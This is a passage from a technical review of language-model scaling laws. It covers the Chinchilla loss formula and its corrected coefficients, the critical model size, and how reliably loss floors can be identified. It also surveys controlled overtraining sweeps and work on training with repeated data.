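For a model with 1 billion parameters, N^0.34 is about 1,150, so the size term is 406.4 / 1,150 = 0.35 and the floor is 1.69 + 0.35 = 2.04. At 20 tokens per parameter (20 billion tokens), D^0.28 is about 766, so the token term is 0.54 and the loss is 2.58. The loss falls to 2.33 at 200 tokens per parameter, 2.19 at 2,000 and 2.12 at 20,000. Each tenfold increase in tokens removes about 47% of the remaining distance to the floor. Going from 2,000 to 20,000 tokens per parameter lowers the loss by 0.07, which is almost as much as the difference in loss between Chinchilla and Gopher on Wikipedia text, but it takes 18 trillion more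 tokens.

Saturation is therefore a matter of degree. The token term contains D but not N, so two models trained on the same number of tokens are equally far above their loss floors, whatever their sizes. At the same number of tokens per parameter, the smaller model is farther above its floor because it has trained on fewer tokens. At 2,000 tokens per parameter, a 100-million-parameter model has trained on 200 billion tokens, and its loss is 0.28 above its floor of 2.46. A 10-billion-parameter model has trained on 20 trillion tokens, and its loss is 0.08 above its floor of 1.85. The small model can never match the large one, but it has more to gain from further training.

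### Epoch AI's correction

The 2022 coefficients contain errors. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered the results of the original runs from the 2022 paper's plots and fitted the same formula again. They found that the errors arose because the fitting software had stopped before it found the best values and the paper's main text rounded the coefficients enough to bias the predictions. The 2022 confidence intervals were also implausibly narrow. Intervals that tight would have required more than 600,000 training runs, and Hoffmann's team had probably done fewer than 500.

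The error shows up in the formula's own recommendation. With the coefficients as printed, the best token count for Chinchilla's 70 billion parameters comes out at about 7.7 trillion, or 109 tokens per parameter, which contradicts the rule of 20 that the same paper recommends. The corrected formula gives about 18:

L(N, D) = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

The table compares the two versions for a model with 1 billion parameters.

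| Tokens per parameter | Training tokens | Loss, 2022 coefficients | Loss, corrected coefficients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 billion | 2.58 | 2.53 |
| 200 | 200 billion | 2.33 | 2.33 |
| 2,000 | 2 trillion | 2.19 | 2.24 |
| 20,000 | 20 trillion | 2.12 | 2.20 |
| no limit (the floor) | | 2.04 | 2.17 |

With the corrected coefficients, the floor is higher and the model approaches it faster. Each tenfold increase in tokens removes about 57% of the remaining gap. Doubling the tokens from 2 trillion to 4 trillion lowers the loss by 0.015 with these coefficients, compared with 0.026 with the 2022 ones. A developer who requires a gain of at least 0.020 from the next doubling would stop at about 0.9 trillion tokens under the corrected formula and about 5 trillion under the 2022 version, regardless of the model's size.

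The corrected formula puts Llama 3 8B closer to its floor than SmolLM2-135M, even though Llama 3 8B has only about 1,900 tokens per parameter and SmolLM2-135M has about 14,800. This is because Llama 3 8B trained on more tokens in total, 15 trillion compared with 2 trillion. The formula's estimates are 0.032 above the floor for Llama 3 8B and 0.066 for SmolLM2-135M. These figures are rough because both models trained on different text from the 2022 runs.

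### The critical model size

The same formula shows how far a developer can shrink a model and make up for it with more training. The starting point is a compute-optimal model. Adding 1% to its parameters costs as much computation as adding 1% to its tokens, so at the optimum both must lower the loss by the same amount. If they did not, the developer could do better by moving computation from one to the other. This gives

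αA/N^α = βB/D^β

so the token term is α/β times the size term.

Now suppose the developer cuts the model to a fraction k of its optimal size and multiplies the tokens by m. The size term grows by a factor of 1/k^α and the token term shrinks by a factor of 1/m^β. For the loss to stay the same,

1/k^α + (α/β)/m^β = 1 + α/β

and solving for m gives

m = [1 − (β/α)(1/k^α − 1)]^(−1/β)

The training computation changes by a factor of k × m. This factor does not depend on N or D, so the trade-off is the same for every compute budget.

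| Size relative to the optimum | Training computation, 2022 coefficients | Training computation, corrected coefficients |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 1.03 times | 1.03 times |
| 50% | 1.21 times | 1.26 times |
| 30% | 2.1 times | 2.6 times |
| 25% | 2.9 times | 4.5 times |
| 20% | 5.3 times | 14 times |
| 15% | 20 times | about 10,000 times |
| 10% | about 85,000 times | impossible |

Harm de Vries published this calculation in 2023, using the 2022 coefficients, and called the region around 30% the critical model size. Halving the model takes about 20% more computation, but cutting it to 30% takes about 100% more, and the extra computation rises steeply below that size. De Vries meant the critical size as a zone of diminishing returns, not a sharp threshold.

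The formula also has a hard limit. The term in square brackets reaches zero when 1/k^α equals 1 + α/β, which happens at

k = (1 + α/β)^(−1/α)

With the 2022 coefficients, k is 0.097, so the limit is just under 10% of the optimal size. With the corrected coefficients, it is about 15%. A model smaller than the limit has a loss floor above the target loss, so it cannot reach the target with any number of training tokens.

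Near the limit, small changes in the exponents greatly change the predicted amount of computation. The blog Educating Silicon repeated De Vries's calculation after the correction and found that a model at 15% of the optimal size would need almost 600,000 times the computation. Rounding the exponents to 0.35 and 0.37 reproduces that figure, while the four-digit exponents give about 10,000 times. Both are far too large to be practical.

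The limit also restricts how well a small model can perform. With unlimited tokens, a 1-billion-parameter model could match a compute-optimal model of about 10 billion parameters according to the 2022 coefficients, or about 7 billion according to the corrected ones. Llama 3 8B is in De Vries's critical region. By the corrected formula, its 15 trillion tokens give it the loss of a compute-optimal model with about 34 billion parameters, at 5.5 times that model's training computation. The extra training can still be worthwhile for a heavily used model, because the 8B model needs only about a quarter of the larger model's computation per token.

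### Did the small models stop too early?

The July 2023 blog post *Chinchilla's Death* disputes the idea that small models run out of capacity. It argues that Hoffmann's team stopped training each small model once a larger one overtook it, so nobody knew how the small model would have done with more training. The post plots loss against GPU-hours (graphics cards multiplied by hours run) for Meta's LLaMA models, which trained for much longer. A small model first learns faster than a larger one, then slows down and falls behind, and later enters a long, nearly straight decline in loss that seems to bring it level again. The post concludes that a developer might do better to train a 7-billion-parameter model on trillions of tokens, for seven epochs, than to train a larger model.

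The post describes the procedure incorrectly. Hoffmann and colleagues trained each model size on four schedule lengths spanning a factor of 16, and did not stop a run when a larger model overtook it. The post is right about the gap in the evidence, though, because their runs reached at most a few hundred tokens per parameter. The formula's predictions for 2,000 or 20,000 tokens per parameter are extrapolations.

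The LLaMA curves are weak evidence for the post's conclusion. Meta used a cosine schedule, so at a given number of GPU-hours a small model may be close to finishing its schedule while a larger one still has a high learning rate, which raises its loss. This difference accounts for part of the small model's apparent catch-up. The post notes that the schedule flattens the end of each curve, but it treats the straight part as a steady rate of learning. Extrapolating the straight part is also unreliable, because the line would eventually predict a loss below zero.

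The formula gives a different forecast for the post's main example. LLaMA 2 7B took 184,320 GPU-hours to train and the 70B model took 1,720,320. With the 70B model's computing time, the 7B model could have processed about 18.7 trillion tokens, or 2,700 per parameter. The corrected formula predicts a loss of 2.03 for that run, against 1.96 for the 70B model on 2 trillion tokens. It puts the 7B model's floor at 2.00, so the smaller model would never catch up. With the 2022 coefficients, the 7B model still has a higher loss at equal computing time (1.95 against 1.92), but its floor is 1.87, so with much more computation it would eventually beat the 70B model's result. These forecasts rely on the formula the post disputes, so only long runs of small models can refute the post. Sardana and colleagues later refitted the coefficients on runs of up to 10,000 tokens per parameter.

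### A curve that can only fall

Adding tokens always lowers the predicted loss, because B/D^β shrinks as D grows and nothing else in the formula depends on D. The formula therefore cannot predict overfitting or late degradation. Even a fit to a run that got worse at the end would produce a falling curve.

Hoffmann's runs all used less than one epoch of text, so they had little chance to overfit. Researchers also usually want the formula to describe models that trained well. Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026), in *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, define L(N, D) as the lowest loss over all the training settings tried. When they reanalysed the 2022 data, they followed Besiroglu and colleagues in discarding the five runs with the highest losses, which appeared to have trained badly. Discarding them is reasonable for estimating the best achievable loss, but it removes the runs that would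 show late degradation.

Some newer formulas, such as Bryant and Liu's, include a term for overfitting, but researchers need runs on repeated text to estimate it. The simple formula is still a useful baseline for a run on new text. If it predicts a clear fall in loss but the measured loss after cooldown levels off or rises, the developer should look for a problem in the training process or in the formula's coefficients.

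### How well the runs determine the floor

The floor depends on separating the size term from the token term, and many published fits rest on runs that can barely separate them. Kricheli, Reid and colleagues (2026), in *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation*, analyse what happens when every run uses the same number of tokens per parameter. If that number is r, then D = r × N, and the formula becomes

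L = E + A/N^α + (B/r^β)/N^β

The exponents α and β are usually close. If they were equal, the two terms would merge into (A + B/r^α)/N^α, and the runs would determine the sum A + B/r^α but not A and B separately.

Suppose, for example, that both exponents are 0.35 and every run has 20 tokens per parameter. A fit with A = 400 and B = 1,000 then predicts the same loss for every run in the data as a fit with A = 200 and B = 1,571. But for a model with 1 billion parameters, the floor is 0.14 higher under the first fit than under the second. That is about as much as the 2022 formula predicts the model's loss would fall if training went from 200 to 2,000 tokens per parameter.

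The two terms are hard to tell apart with the 2022 exponents, 0.34 and 0.28. For the model sizes that Kricheli and colleagues used, the confidence interval for A alone was roughly 10,000 times as wide as that for the combined coefficient. They also proved that the problem worsens with the inverse square of the gap between the exponents.

They tested the theory on about 1,900 models with 5 million to 77 million parameters, using five collections of text. One set of runs used 12 ratios between 1 and 5 tokens per parameter. The other crossed ten model sizes with 12 token counts, so that size and training length varied independently. They fitted four scaling formulas to each set and compared the errors on runs just outside the range of both. The formulas predicted better when fitted to the second set in 97.3% of 1,500 comparisons, and their typical error fell from 0.237 to 0.156.

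The 1,500 comparisons reuse the same trained models and vary only the random starting points of the fits, so they are not independent. The models were tiny, and most of the token-to-parameter ratios were below the compute-optimal point. In a small trial with 10 to 15 tokens per parameter, the second design did better in only 19 of 30 comparisons, which could be chance. In public data from other studies, including much larger models, designs with more varied ratios did no better overall when the number of runs was equal. The mathematical argument is therefore stronger than the experimental evidence for models of the size that developers release.

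Fitting the formula to runs at widely separated ratios of tokens to parameters helps a developer separate its two terms. Kricheli and colleagues found that 20 runs split evenly between 20 and 400 tokens per parameter met their standard for doing this. Of 24 published designs, 13 failed the same test. The 2022 design passed easily because its ratios differed by a factor of about 9,500, so its errors came from fitting and rounding rather than from too narrow a range of ratios. *ScAn-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of methods for scaling analysis, also found that the formula can fit the losses well without recovering the coefficients that generated them.

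A wide range of ratios does not help if the formula has the wrong shape. The 2022 formula adds the size and token terms, which implies that the benefit of extra text is the same for a small model as for a large one. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, tested this assumption on two grids of runs, with 404 and 134 combinations of size and token count. They found that increasing both together lowers the loss by more than the separate terms predict. Their formula raises the sum to a power k:

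L(N, D) = (A/N^α + B/D^β)^k + E

When k is 1, this is the 2022 formula. The best values of k on the two grids were between 0.31 and 0.45. The additive formula was accurate for balanced runs but wrong by several percent where size and token count were most unequal, including for small models trained for a long time. When Videau and colleagues predicted runs longer than those in the fit, the average error fell from 1.98% to 0.88% on one grid and from 1.44% to 0.58% on the other. An error of 2% on a loss of 2.2 is 0.044, which is larger than the gain from doubling a 2-trillion-token run under either set of Chinchilla coefficients.

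The new formula also predicts that small models saturate sooner than they would under the additive formula. Once the token term is much smaller than the size term, the gap to the floor shrinks in proportion to 1/D^β in both formulas, but the new formula's fitted β is larger. Each tenfold increase in tokens then removes about 59% of the gap on the first grid and 77% on the second, compared with 42% and 51% for the additive fits. The effect may not be general, since the best k for the original Chinchilla data was much closer to 1.

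The loss floor, E, remains uncertain in both formulas. E was 0.45 on the first grid and 1.75 on the second in the additive fit, compared with 0.03 and 1.14 in the new one. Videau and colleagues do not conclude that the floor disappears. They explain that none of their runs was long or large enough for the loss to saturate, so a slowly shrinking term and a constant one fit the data about equally well.

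Another way to relax the assumption is to fit each model size separately, as Barkeshli and colleagues did with the 2022 data. They gave each size its own floor and token exponent. The average squared error was about six times lower than with a single formula for all sizes, partly because the separate fits have many more adjustable numbers. The token exponents mostly lay between 0.3 and 0.6. With an exponent of 0.3, a tenfold increase in tokens removes half of the remaining gap to the floor, and with 0.6 it removes three quarters. To forecast one small model, a developer would do better to fit the curve to runs of that size than to use an exponent from a formula for all sizes.

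The fitted scaling law also depends on which checkpoints are used. McLeish and colleagues refitted their scaling laws on different subsets of the more than 4,000 checkpoints they released, and compared the exponent a in the rule that the best model size grows in proportion to compute^a. Picking the best model at each compute budget gave 0.46 from all the checkpoints but 0.80 from only those after 120 billion tokens. The parametric formula was steadier, giving 0.70 and 0.75. Both of its values are above the Chinchilla value of about 0.5, which affects the critical model size. In the formula a equals β/(α + β), so if α stays at 0.35, raising a from 0.5 to 0.7 moves the hard limit from 14% of the optimal size to 36%.

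The formula has done better in some tests. When McLeish and colleagues fitted it only to models with fewer than 1.8 billion parameters, it predicted the loss of their larger models with an average error of 0.63%. Leaving out one model at a time changed the recommended ratio of tokens to parameters by much less than the gap between the Kaplan and Chinchilla rules. These results support using the formula to choose a model's size and to predict the loss of larger models trained in the same way. They are much weaker evidence about the loss floor, because these tests held out models by size, and testing the floor requires holding out the longest runs of the smallest models.

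## Controlled training runs on text seen only once

The best test of a scaling formula's loss floor is to train small models far past the compute-optimal point on text they have not seen before. Two groups did this in 2023 and 2024, varying both model size and token count. Neither found a ratio of tokens to parameters at which the loss stopped falling, but nearly all their runs used 1,000 tokens per parameter or fewer.

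### Up to 10,000 tokens per parameter

Sardana and colleagues had calculated that heavily used models should train on hundreds or thousands of tokens per parameter, and they trained 47 models to check that such long runs are worthwhile. The models used MPT, a transformer design from their own company, and trained on web text and code. The team had trillions of tokens, so no model saw the same text twice. They lacked the computing power to train the larger models on as many tokens per parameter as the smallest one.

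| Parameters | Number of runs | Highest tokens per parameter | Tokens in the longest run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 151 million | 12 | 10,000 | 1.5 trillion |
| 367 million | 10 | 1,000 | 367 billion |
| 749 million | 9 | 500 | 375 billion |
| 1.26 billion | 8 | 250 | 315 billion |
| 2.46 billion | 7 | 500 | 1.2 trillion |
| 6.05 billion | 1 | 20 | 121 billion |

Each of the 47 runs had its own token count and cosine schedule, so the results avoid the bias of mid-run checkpoints. The loss of the 151-million-parameter model was still falling at 10,000 tokens per parameter, and the larger models' loss did not flatten within their shorter ranges. The team also rescaled scores on nearly 30 benchmark tasks so that random guessing scores 0 and a perfect result scores 1. The average of these scores kept rising with the number of tokens per parameter.

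A small model can keep improving towards a floor that is above a larger model's loss, so Sardana and colleagues were wrong to take the absence of a plateau as evidence against a critical model size. Small models also do not always improve steadily. Pythia-160M, which is almost the same size as their smallest model, got worse late in training.

The evidence above 1,000 tokens per parameter comes from two runs of a 151-million-parameter model, which differ in batch size as well as length. The model normally trained on batches of 160 sequences, but the team used 960 for the run at 10,000 tokens per parameter because of problems with its computing resources. That run used twice as many tokens as the run at 5,000 but made only a third as many weight updates. *How to Allocate Your Tokens?* (2026) fits a scaling law that includes batch size and the number of training steps, and in that law the best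 batch size depends on the total number of tokens. The change in batch size may therefore have raised or lowered the final loss by an unknown amount.

### How longer runs change the fitted formula

Sardana and colleagues then fitted the Chinchilla formula, E + A/N^α + B/D^β, four times. The first fit used only runs with at most 100 tokens per parameter, and each later fit added longer runs. The table gives the coefficients from each fit and two predictions calculated from them for the 151-million-parameter model. The predictions are approximate because the published exponents have only two decimal places.

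| Runs in the fit | α | β | A | B | E | Predicted floor | Predicted fall in loss from 1,000 to 10,000 tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| up to 100 tokens per parameter | 0.08 | 0.13 | 7.199 | 25.97 | 0.17 | 1.8 | 0.24 |
| up to 250 | 0.13 | 0.16 | 14.23 | 39.54 | 0.98 | 2.2 | 0.20 |
| up to 500 | 0.13 | 0.16 | 17.07 | 35.80 | 0.95 | 2.4 | 0.18 |
| all runs | 0.18 | 0.24 | 33.66 | 138.9 | 1.45 | 2.6 | 0.12 |

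Including longer runs in the fit halves the predicted gain from the next tenfold increase in tokens, even though the exponent β rises. The higher β means that each tenfold increase removes a larger share of the gap to the floor, 42% with all the runs compared with 26% with the shortest ones. But the floor also rises, which reduces the gap at 1,000 tokens per parameter from about 0.91 with the shortest runs to 0.29 with all of them.

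A developer who fits the formula to runs of ordinary length would therefore expect about twice as much benefit from very long training as the full set of runs supports. Sardana and colleagues conclude that small models keep learning at extreme ratios of tokens to parameters, but more slowly than such fits predict. They apply this to Meta's models of about 7 billion parameters, which trained on 1 trillion tokens in the first generation, 2 trillion in the second and 15 trillion in the third. A developer using an ordinary fit would attribute too much of the improvement between generations to the extra tokens and too little to better data and design.

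The design of the short fits probably causes part of the shift in the coefficients. Kricheli and colleagues expect the full sweep to determine the coefficients well because its ratios vary widely. By the same test, the shortest runs determine them poorly, because their ratios of 10 to 100 are too close together to separate the size term from the token term. The low floor in the first row may therefore reflect a poorly determined fit as well as a real difference between short and long runs. Either way, the developer needs some long runs in the fit.

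Adding long runs did not fully solve the problem. None of the four fits matched the long runs of the 151-million-parameter model well, and Sardana and colleagues suspect that the formula is not flexible enough to describe both very small and larger models. Videau and colleagues later also found that the additive formula is inaccurate for small models trained for a long time. The last two columns therefore give predictions for the model on which the formula is least reliable, and they are more useful for comparing the fits with one another than for predicting that model's loss.

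The fit to all the runs predicts that doubling the tokens from 5,000 to 10,000 per parameter lowers the loss by about 0.03, roughly the typical difference between repeats of a run in the experiments that Bryant and Liu examined. Sardana and colleagues trained one model per setting, so their last doubling alone cannot show whether the model was still learning. The predicted fall in loss from 1,000 to 10,000 tokens per parameter is several times larger than this difference between repeats.

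### Loss at a fixed degree of overtraining

Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2024), in *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks*, tested whether short training runs can predict the result of a long one. They trained 104 models with 11 million to 6.9 billion parameters on three collections of web text: C4 (138 billion tokens), RefinedWeb (600 billion) and RedPajama (1.15 trillion). They trained four sizes of model, up to 411 million parameters, at ratios from 5 to 640 tokens per parameter, doubling at each step. They trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model at 20 tokens per parameter and at the highest ratio each collection allowed without repeating text, which was 80 on C4, 320 on RefinedWeb and 640 on RedPajama. They trained the largest model only at 20. Each setting had one run, as in the earlier sweep.

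The team chose the model shapes and training settings by searching through 435 small models, all trained on 20 tokens per parameter, and kept those settings at every other ratio. The longer runs might have done better with settings chosen for them. Some of the smaller models in the search beat the trend for their compute, and these had made more weight updates than their neighbours. This is a reason to worry about the change of batch size in Sardana's longest run, because changing the batch size changes the number of updates per token.

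The main finding concerns the reducible loss, which is the loss minus the constant E. For models trained at the same ratio of tokens to parameters, the reducible loss follows a power law in the training compute C:

L − E = λ × C^−η

On logarithmic axes this is a straight line with slope −η. Gadre and colleagues found that λ changed with the ratio while η stayed almost the same, so the lines for different ratios were nearly parallel.

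The Chinchilla formula explains this pattern. Let M be the number of tokens per parameter, D/N. Since C = 6 × N × D, the model size is N = √(C/6M) and the token count is D = √(C × M/6). If α and β are equal, as Gadre and colleagues assumed, putting these into the formula gives

L = E + (a × M^η + b × M^−η) × C^−η

where η is half of α, and a and b are A and B multiplied by 6^η. At a given compute budget, a higher M means a smaller model, which raises the first term in the brackets, and more tokens, which lowers the second. The fit for models trained on RedPajama has E = 1.84, a = 212, b = 367 and η = 0.136. With these values, a model trained on 640 tokens per parameter has a reducible loss 18% higher than one trained on 20 with the same compute, and it needs about 3.3 times the compute to match it.

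Sardana and colleagues also found nearly parallel lines, for ratios from 20 to 500, and wrote that loss falls at similar rates for each additional unit of compute in both regimes. Moving along one of these lines increases the model's size together with its training tokens, whereas a model of fixed size moves from line to line as it trains for longer, and its loss approaches a floor. Parallel lines are therefore compatible with a small model that has almost stopped improving.

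The formula is less reliable outside the range of ratios used to fit it. Gadre and colleagues used the fitted coefficients to calculate compute-optimal ratios of 3.4 tokens per parameter on C4, 5.9 on RefinedWeb and 7.4 on RedPajama. But in the actual runs, 5 tokens per parameter was too few, and any ratio from about 10 to 80 came close to the best result. They attribute the mismatch to fitting the formula only to runs with at least 20 tokens per parameter and tuning the settings at 20.

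### Predicting a 900-billion-token run

Gadre and colleagues fitted the formula to just five runs. Four were models of 11, 79, 154 and 411 million parameters trained on 20 tokens per parameter, and the fifth was the 11-million-parameter model trained on 320 tokens per parameter. The five runs together took 2.4 × 10¹⁹ operations, or about 100 hours on one A100 graphics card. Gadre and colleagues then used the formula to predict the loss on held-out C4 text of the 1.4-billion-parameter model trained on 900 billion tokens of RedPajama, which took over 300 times as much compute as the five runs combined. The prediction was within 0.7% of the measured loss. The error was also 0.7% for the 6.9-billion-parameter model trained on 138 billion tokens.

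This is a strong result, given that the only overtrained run in the fit was a model less than a hundredth the size of the target. But the prediction is too imprecise to show whether the target model was still learning at the end of training. The formula predicts a loss of about 2.54, so an error of 0.7% is about 0.018. That is about half of the 0.034 by which the formula predicts the loss fell during the last doubling, from 450 to 900 billion tokens. An error of this size matters little to a developer choosing a model's size but a great deal to one deciding when to stop training.

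The loss prediction was much less accurate on held-out text from RedPajama, the mixture the model had trained on. The actual loss was lower than predicted, with an error of 15.4%. Gadre and colleagues suggest that a longer run is more likely to have included near-copies of the held-out documents.

If that explanation is correct, it also affects the earlier sweep. Sardana and colleagues measured training loss averaged over the last ten batches of each run, which came from the same mixture as the rest of the training text. Near-copies in a collection of trillions of tokens would lower that loss more in the longest runs and could hide a plateau. The average benchmark score also rose, which is separate evidence that the models were still improving, although the web text may have contained benchmark questions.

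Predictions for other kinds of text varied in accuracy. For models trained on C4, which its creators had filtered for English, the errors were often large on program code and on the Penn Treebank, an older collection of annotated English text, but never more than 7.6% on German web text. A formula fitted to losses on English web text may therefore give poor forecasts for a model meant mainly for programming.

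### From loss to benchmark error

Most users care about what a model can do, so Gadre and colleagues also related loss to the share of benchmark questions a model gets wrong. They used 17 of 46 tasks, choosing those on which at least one of their 154-million-parameter models scored 10 percentage points or more above chance. The average error on these tasks followed the curve

Err = ε − k × e^(−γL)

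where L is the loss on held-out C4 text and the team fitted ε, k and γ for each training collection. For models trained on RedPajama the curve is 0.857 − 2.21 × e^(−0.715L). Because perplexity is e^L, the same relation is a power law in perplexity.

The curve is steeper at low losses. A fall in loss from 3.5 to 3.4 lowers the average error by 1.3 percentage points, and a fall from 2.5 to 2.4 lowers it by 2.7. Sardana and colleagues also found in their own models that smaller decreases in loss brought larger gains in accuracy as the loss fell. The benchmark average therefore flattens more slowly than the loss does late in a long run.

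The gains still shrink as training continues. For the 1.4-billion-parameter model, the two formulas together predict that doubling the tokens from 450 to 900 billion lowered the average error by about 0.9 points, and that doubling them again would lower it by about 0.7. Either change would be too small to distinguish from noise on a single benchmark of 1,000 questions.

Forecasting benchmark error took more compute than forecasting loss. The team added a 1.4-billion-parameter model trained on 20 tokens per parameter to the five small runs, for a total of 2.7 × 10²⁰ operations, or about a twentieth of the compute for the 6.9-billion-parameter run. The predicted average error for that run was within 0.05% of the actual error. Without the extra model, the prediction was off by 10.64%, and with other training datasets it was off by 0.14% and 2.94%, so the 0.05% figure was probably partly luck.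 For the 1.4-billion-parameter model trained on 900 billion tokens, the prediction was off by 3.6%. Since the model got about half of the questions wrong, that is nearly 2 percentage points, or roughly the gain from two doublings.

Individual tasks were much harder to predict than the average. For the 6.9-billion-parameter models, the prediction error ranged from 26% to 82% on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible ending for a passage, and from 5% to 29% on ARC-Easy, depending on the training collection. The models' error on ARC-Easy followed the smooth curve, while their error on a set of computer-science problems dropped in steps. Scores on MathQA, a set of mathematics questions, stayed close to chance for every model.

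A smoothly rising average can therefore include tasks on which the models have stopped improving or never started. The average that Sardana and colleagues used includes symbolic problem-solving tasks, such as arithmetic and logic puzzles, and on many of these all the models scored close to zero. A plateau on one of the nearly 30 tasks would barely change the average. Their finding of no plateau applies to general ability, as measured by the average, and leaves open whether long training stops helping with particular skills.

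### Sweeps since 2025

Later work supports the claim that fits to ordinary runs are too optimistic about long ones. Roberts and colleagues fitted two forecasting methods to runs of ordinary length, and both somewhat overestimated how well the overtrained models would do. The method that models loss was off by 2.8% and the one that models accuracy by 8.4%. These are errors in predicting success on benchmark questions over repeated attempts, so they are not directly comparable with Gadre and colleagues' errors in predicting loss. Part of the shortfall may be due to Roberts and colleagues' use of the same untuned training settings for every size and length.

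There is less evidence for models below 100 million parameters, and their training is less stable. In a short student paper, *Training Tiny Language Models*, Wu, Wang and Yang trained models of 30, 50 and 75 million parameters on 5 to 80 tokens per parameter. The loss was still falling at 80 tokens per parameter for all three sizes. At the same compute, however, a larger model trained on fewer tokens did better. For example, a 75-million-parameter model with 5 tokens per parameter reached a loss of 1.35 bits per byte, while a 50-million-parameter model with 20 reached 1.40 and used more compute. Measuring loss per byte of text instead of per token allows comparison between models with different tokenizers.

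Settings that worked for one run often failed for another. With a learning rate extrapolated from larger models, the 50-million-parameter model broke down at 80 tokens per parameter, while the smaller and larger models trained normally. The 75-million-parameter model failed at 40 tokens per parameter but not at 20 or 80. Wu and colleagues also had to change memory settings to run the experiments, and these changes affected the results. A failed long run at this scale may therefore reflect a poor learning rate and be weak evidence of how much the model could still learn.

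Kulkarni, Springer and colleagues (2026) ran a larger sweep that reached much higher ratios of tokens to parameters in *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models*. They trained 108 models of 4 to 75 million parameters on 8 to 128 billion tokens, up to 32,000 tokens per parameter, and found that performance stayed stable under extreme overtraining.

The loss at which a model levels off also depends on how its input text is divided. *Breaking the Token Ceiling* (Marathe, Pagnoni and colleagues, 2026) compared models that read tokens with models that read single bytes. All had 1.28 billion parameters in their main layers, but the token model's large vocabulary brought its total to 1.81 billion. Training used up to 1 trillion bytes of text (about 220 billion tokens), or roughly 120 tokens per parameter for the token model. The token model had the lower loss at small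 compute budgets, but its loss levelled off sooner and the byte models overtook it.

Marathe and colleagues fitted a power law in compute to each type of model. For ordinary training, directly on text, the fitted floor was 0.957 bits per byte for the token model and 0.897 for the byte model. They link the byte model's lower floor to its computation, which is about five times the token model's on the same text. A plateau in a token model with about a billion parameters may therefore partly reflect the token format, and does not prove that a model of that size can learn nothing more from the text.

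The token model was also still improving slightly. By the fitted formula, it was about 0.025 bits per byte above its floor after 1 trillion bytes, and doubling the text would remove about 0.007 of that. This reduction equals a fall of about 0.02 in the loss per token, the unit used for the other sweeps. The floors are extrapolated from runs at one of the three learning rates the team tried, and other rates might give different values.

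No sweep has taken larger models to extreme ratios because, at a fixed number of tokens per parameter, compute grows with the square of model size. Training Sardana's 1.26-billion-parameter model on 10,000 tokens per parameter would take about 70 times as much compute as the longest run of the 151-million-parameter one. Even counting the Gemstones models, which each trained on 350 billion tokens, every controlled run above 1,000 tokens per parameter used a model with fewer than 400 million parameters. SmolLM3, which trained on about 3,700 tokens per parameter, is far larger, with 3 billion parameters.

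## Controlled training runs on repeated text

The sweeps by Sardana, Gadre and their colleagues used new text throughout, so a small model could approach its loss floor but was very unlikely to overfit. To test for overfitting, researchers train a model for many passes over a fixed collection of text and track its loss on held-out text from the same source.

### Why a single pass can hardly overfit

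Each update to the weights makes the tokens in the current batch more probable. Part of this change reflects patterns that many texts share, such as grammar or common facts, and part reflects details found only in that batch. During the first pass through the data, these details help little on the next batch, which is new text, and later updates partly overwrite them.

When the model sees the same documents a second time, any details it has memorized from them lower its training loss but not its held-out loss. Each further pass leaves fewer patterns shared across documents to learn, so more of every update goes into memorizing details. The held-out loss levels off, then rises once memorization does more harm than learning the remaining patterns does good. Much of the harm comes from the model giving too much probability to continuations it saw in training, because confident mistakes raise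 the loss sharply.

By a rough calculation, a model with 1 billion parameters could memorise a small text collection in full but only a small fraction of a large one. At 16 bits per parameter, the model holds 16 billion bits. The corrected Chinchilla formula predicts a loss of about 2.26 nats per token after 1 trillion tokens, so each token contains about 3.3 bits that the model cannot predict, or 3.3 trillion bits in all. Even if the model used every bit for storage, it could memorise only 0.5% of the text. A collection of 200 million tokens, at a loss of about 3.5 nats per token, contains only about 1 billion such bits, one-sixteenth of what the model can hold.

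### Up to four passes

Most later work builds on *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues, 2023). They trained more than 400 models with 10 million to 9 billion parameters, for up to 1,500 passes over the data and up to 900 billion tokens in total. The text came from C4, and each smaller collection was a subset of the larger ones, which limited how much the choice of text affected the results. Each run had its own cosine schedule and continued to the end even if the held-out loss rose.

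The main comparison fixed the model size and the total number of tokens, and varied how many tokens were unique. An 8.7-billion-parameter model trained for four passes over 44 billion tokens finished with a held-out loss only 0.5% higher than the same model trained for one pass over 178 billion. Scores on 19 language tasks did not differ significantly up to about four passes, then began to drop. The team found the same pattern in the loss on OSCAR, a noisier web collection.

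The training loss gave the opposite ranking, because models that trained on fewer unique tokens had seen the same text more often.

Hernandez and colleagues found in 2022 that repeating 0.1% of the training text 100 times made a model significantly worse. Muennighoff and colleagues later repeated all of the training text evenly, which does much less harm.

### The value of repeated tokens

Muennighoff and colleagues summarised their results by converting repeated tokens into an equivalent number of new ones. They assumed that each pass over a text is worth a fixed fraction less than the pass before, which leads to the approximation

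D′ = U + U × R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*))

where U is the number of unique tokens, R is the number of repeats (one less than the number of passes) and R* is a constant. D′ then takes the place of D in the Chinchilla formula. Fitting 182 runs gave R* = 15.39, so each pass is worth about 6% less than the one before.

Suppose a developer has 1 trillion unique tokens and trains on them three times. There are two repeats, so

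D′ = 1 + 15.39 × (1 − e^(−2/15.39)) = 1 + 15.39 × 0.122 = 2.88 trillion

The 3 trillion tokens processed are equivalent to about 2.88 trillion new ones, or 4% fewer. The table gives the result for other numbers of passes.

| Passes over 1 trillion tokens | Equivalent new tokens |
|---|---|
| 2 | 1.97 trillion |
| 3 | 2.88 trillion |
| 4 | 3.73 trillion |
| 16 | 10.6 trillion |
| 100 | 16.4 trillion |

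With the constants the team fitted for C4, three passes lower the predicted loss by 0.027 compared with one pass. Training on 3 trillion new tokens would lower it by 0.028, so repeating the data should work almost as well as using new data.

The estimate is less certain for many passes. The team also fitted the exact sum, which matched the runs slightly better than the approximation. Under the exact sum, three passes are worth 2.97 trillion new tokens, close to the first estimate. But the most that any number of passes can be worth is about 96 trillion, compared with 16.4 trillion under the approximation.

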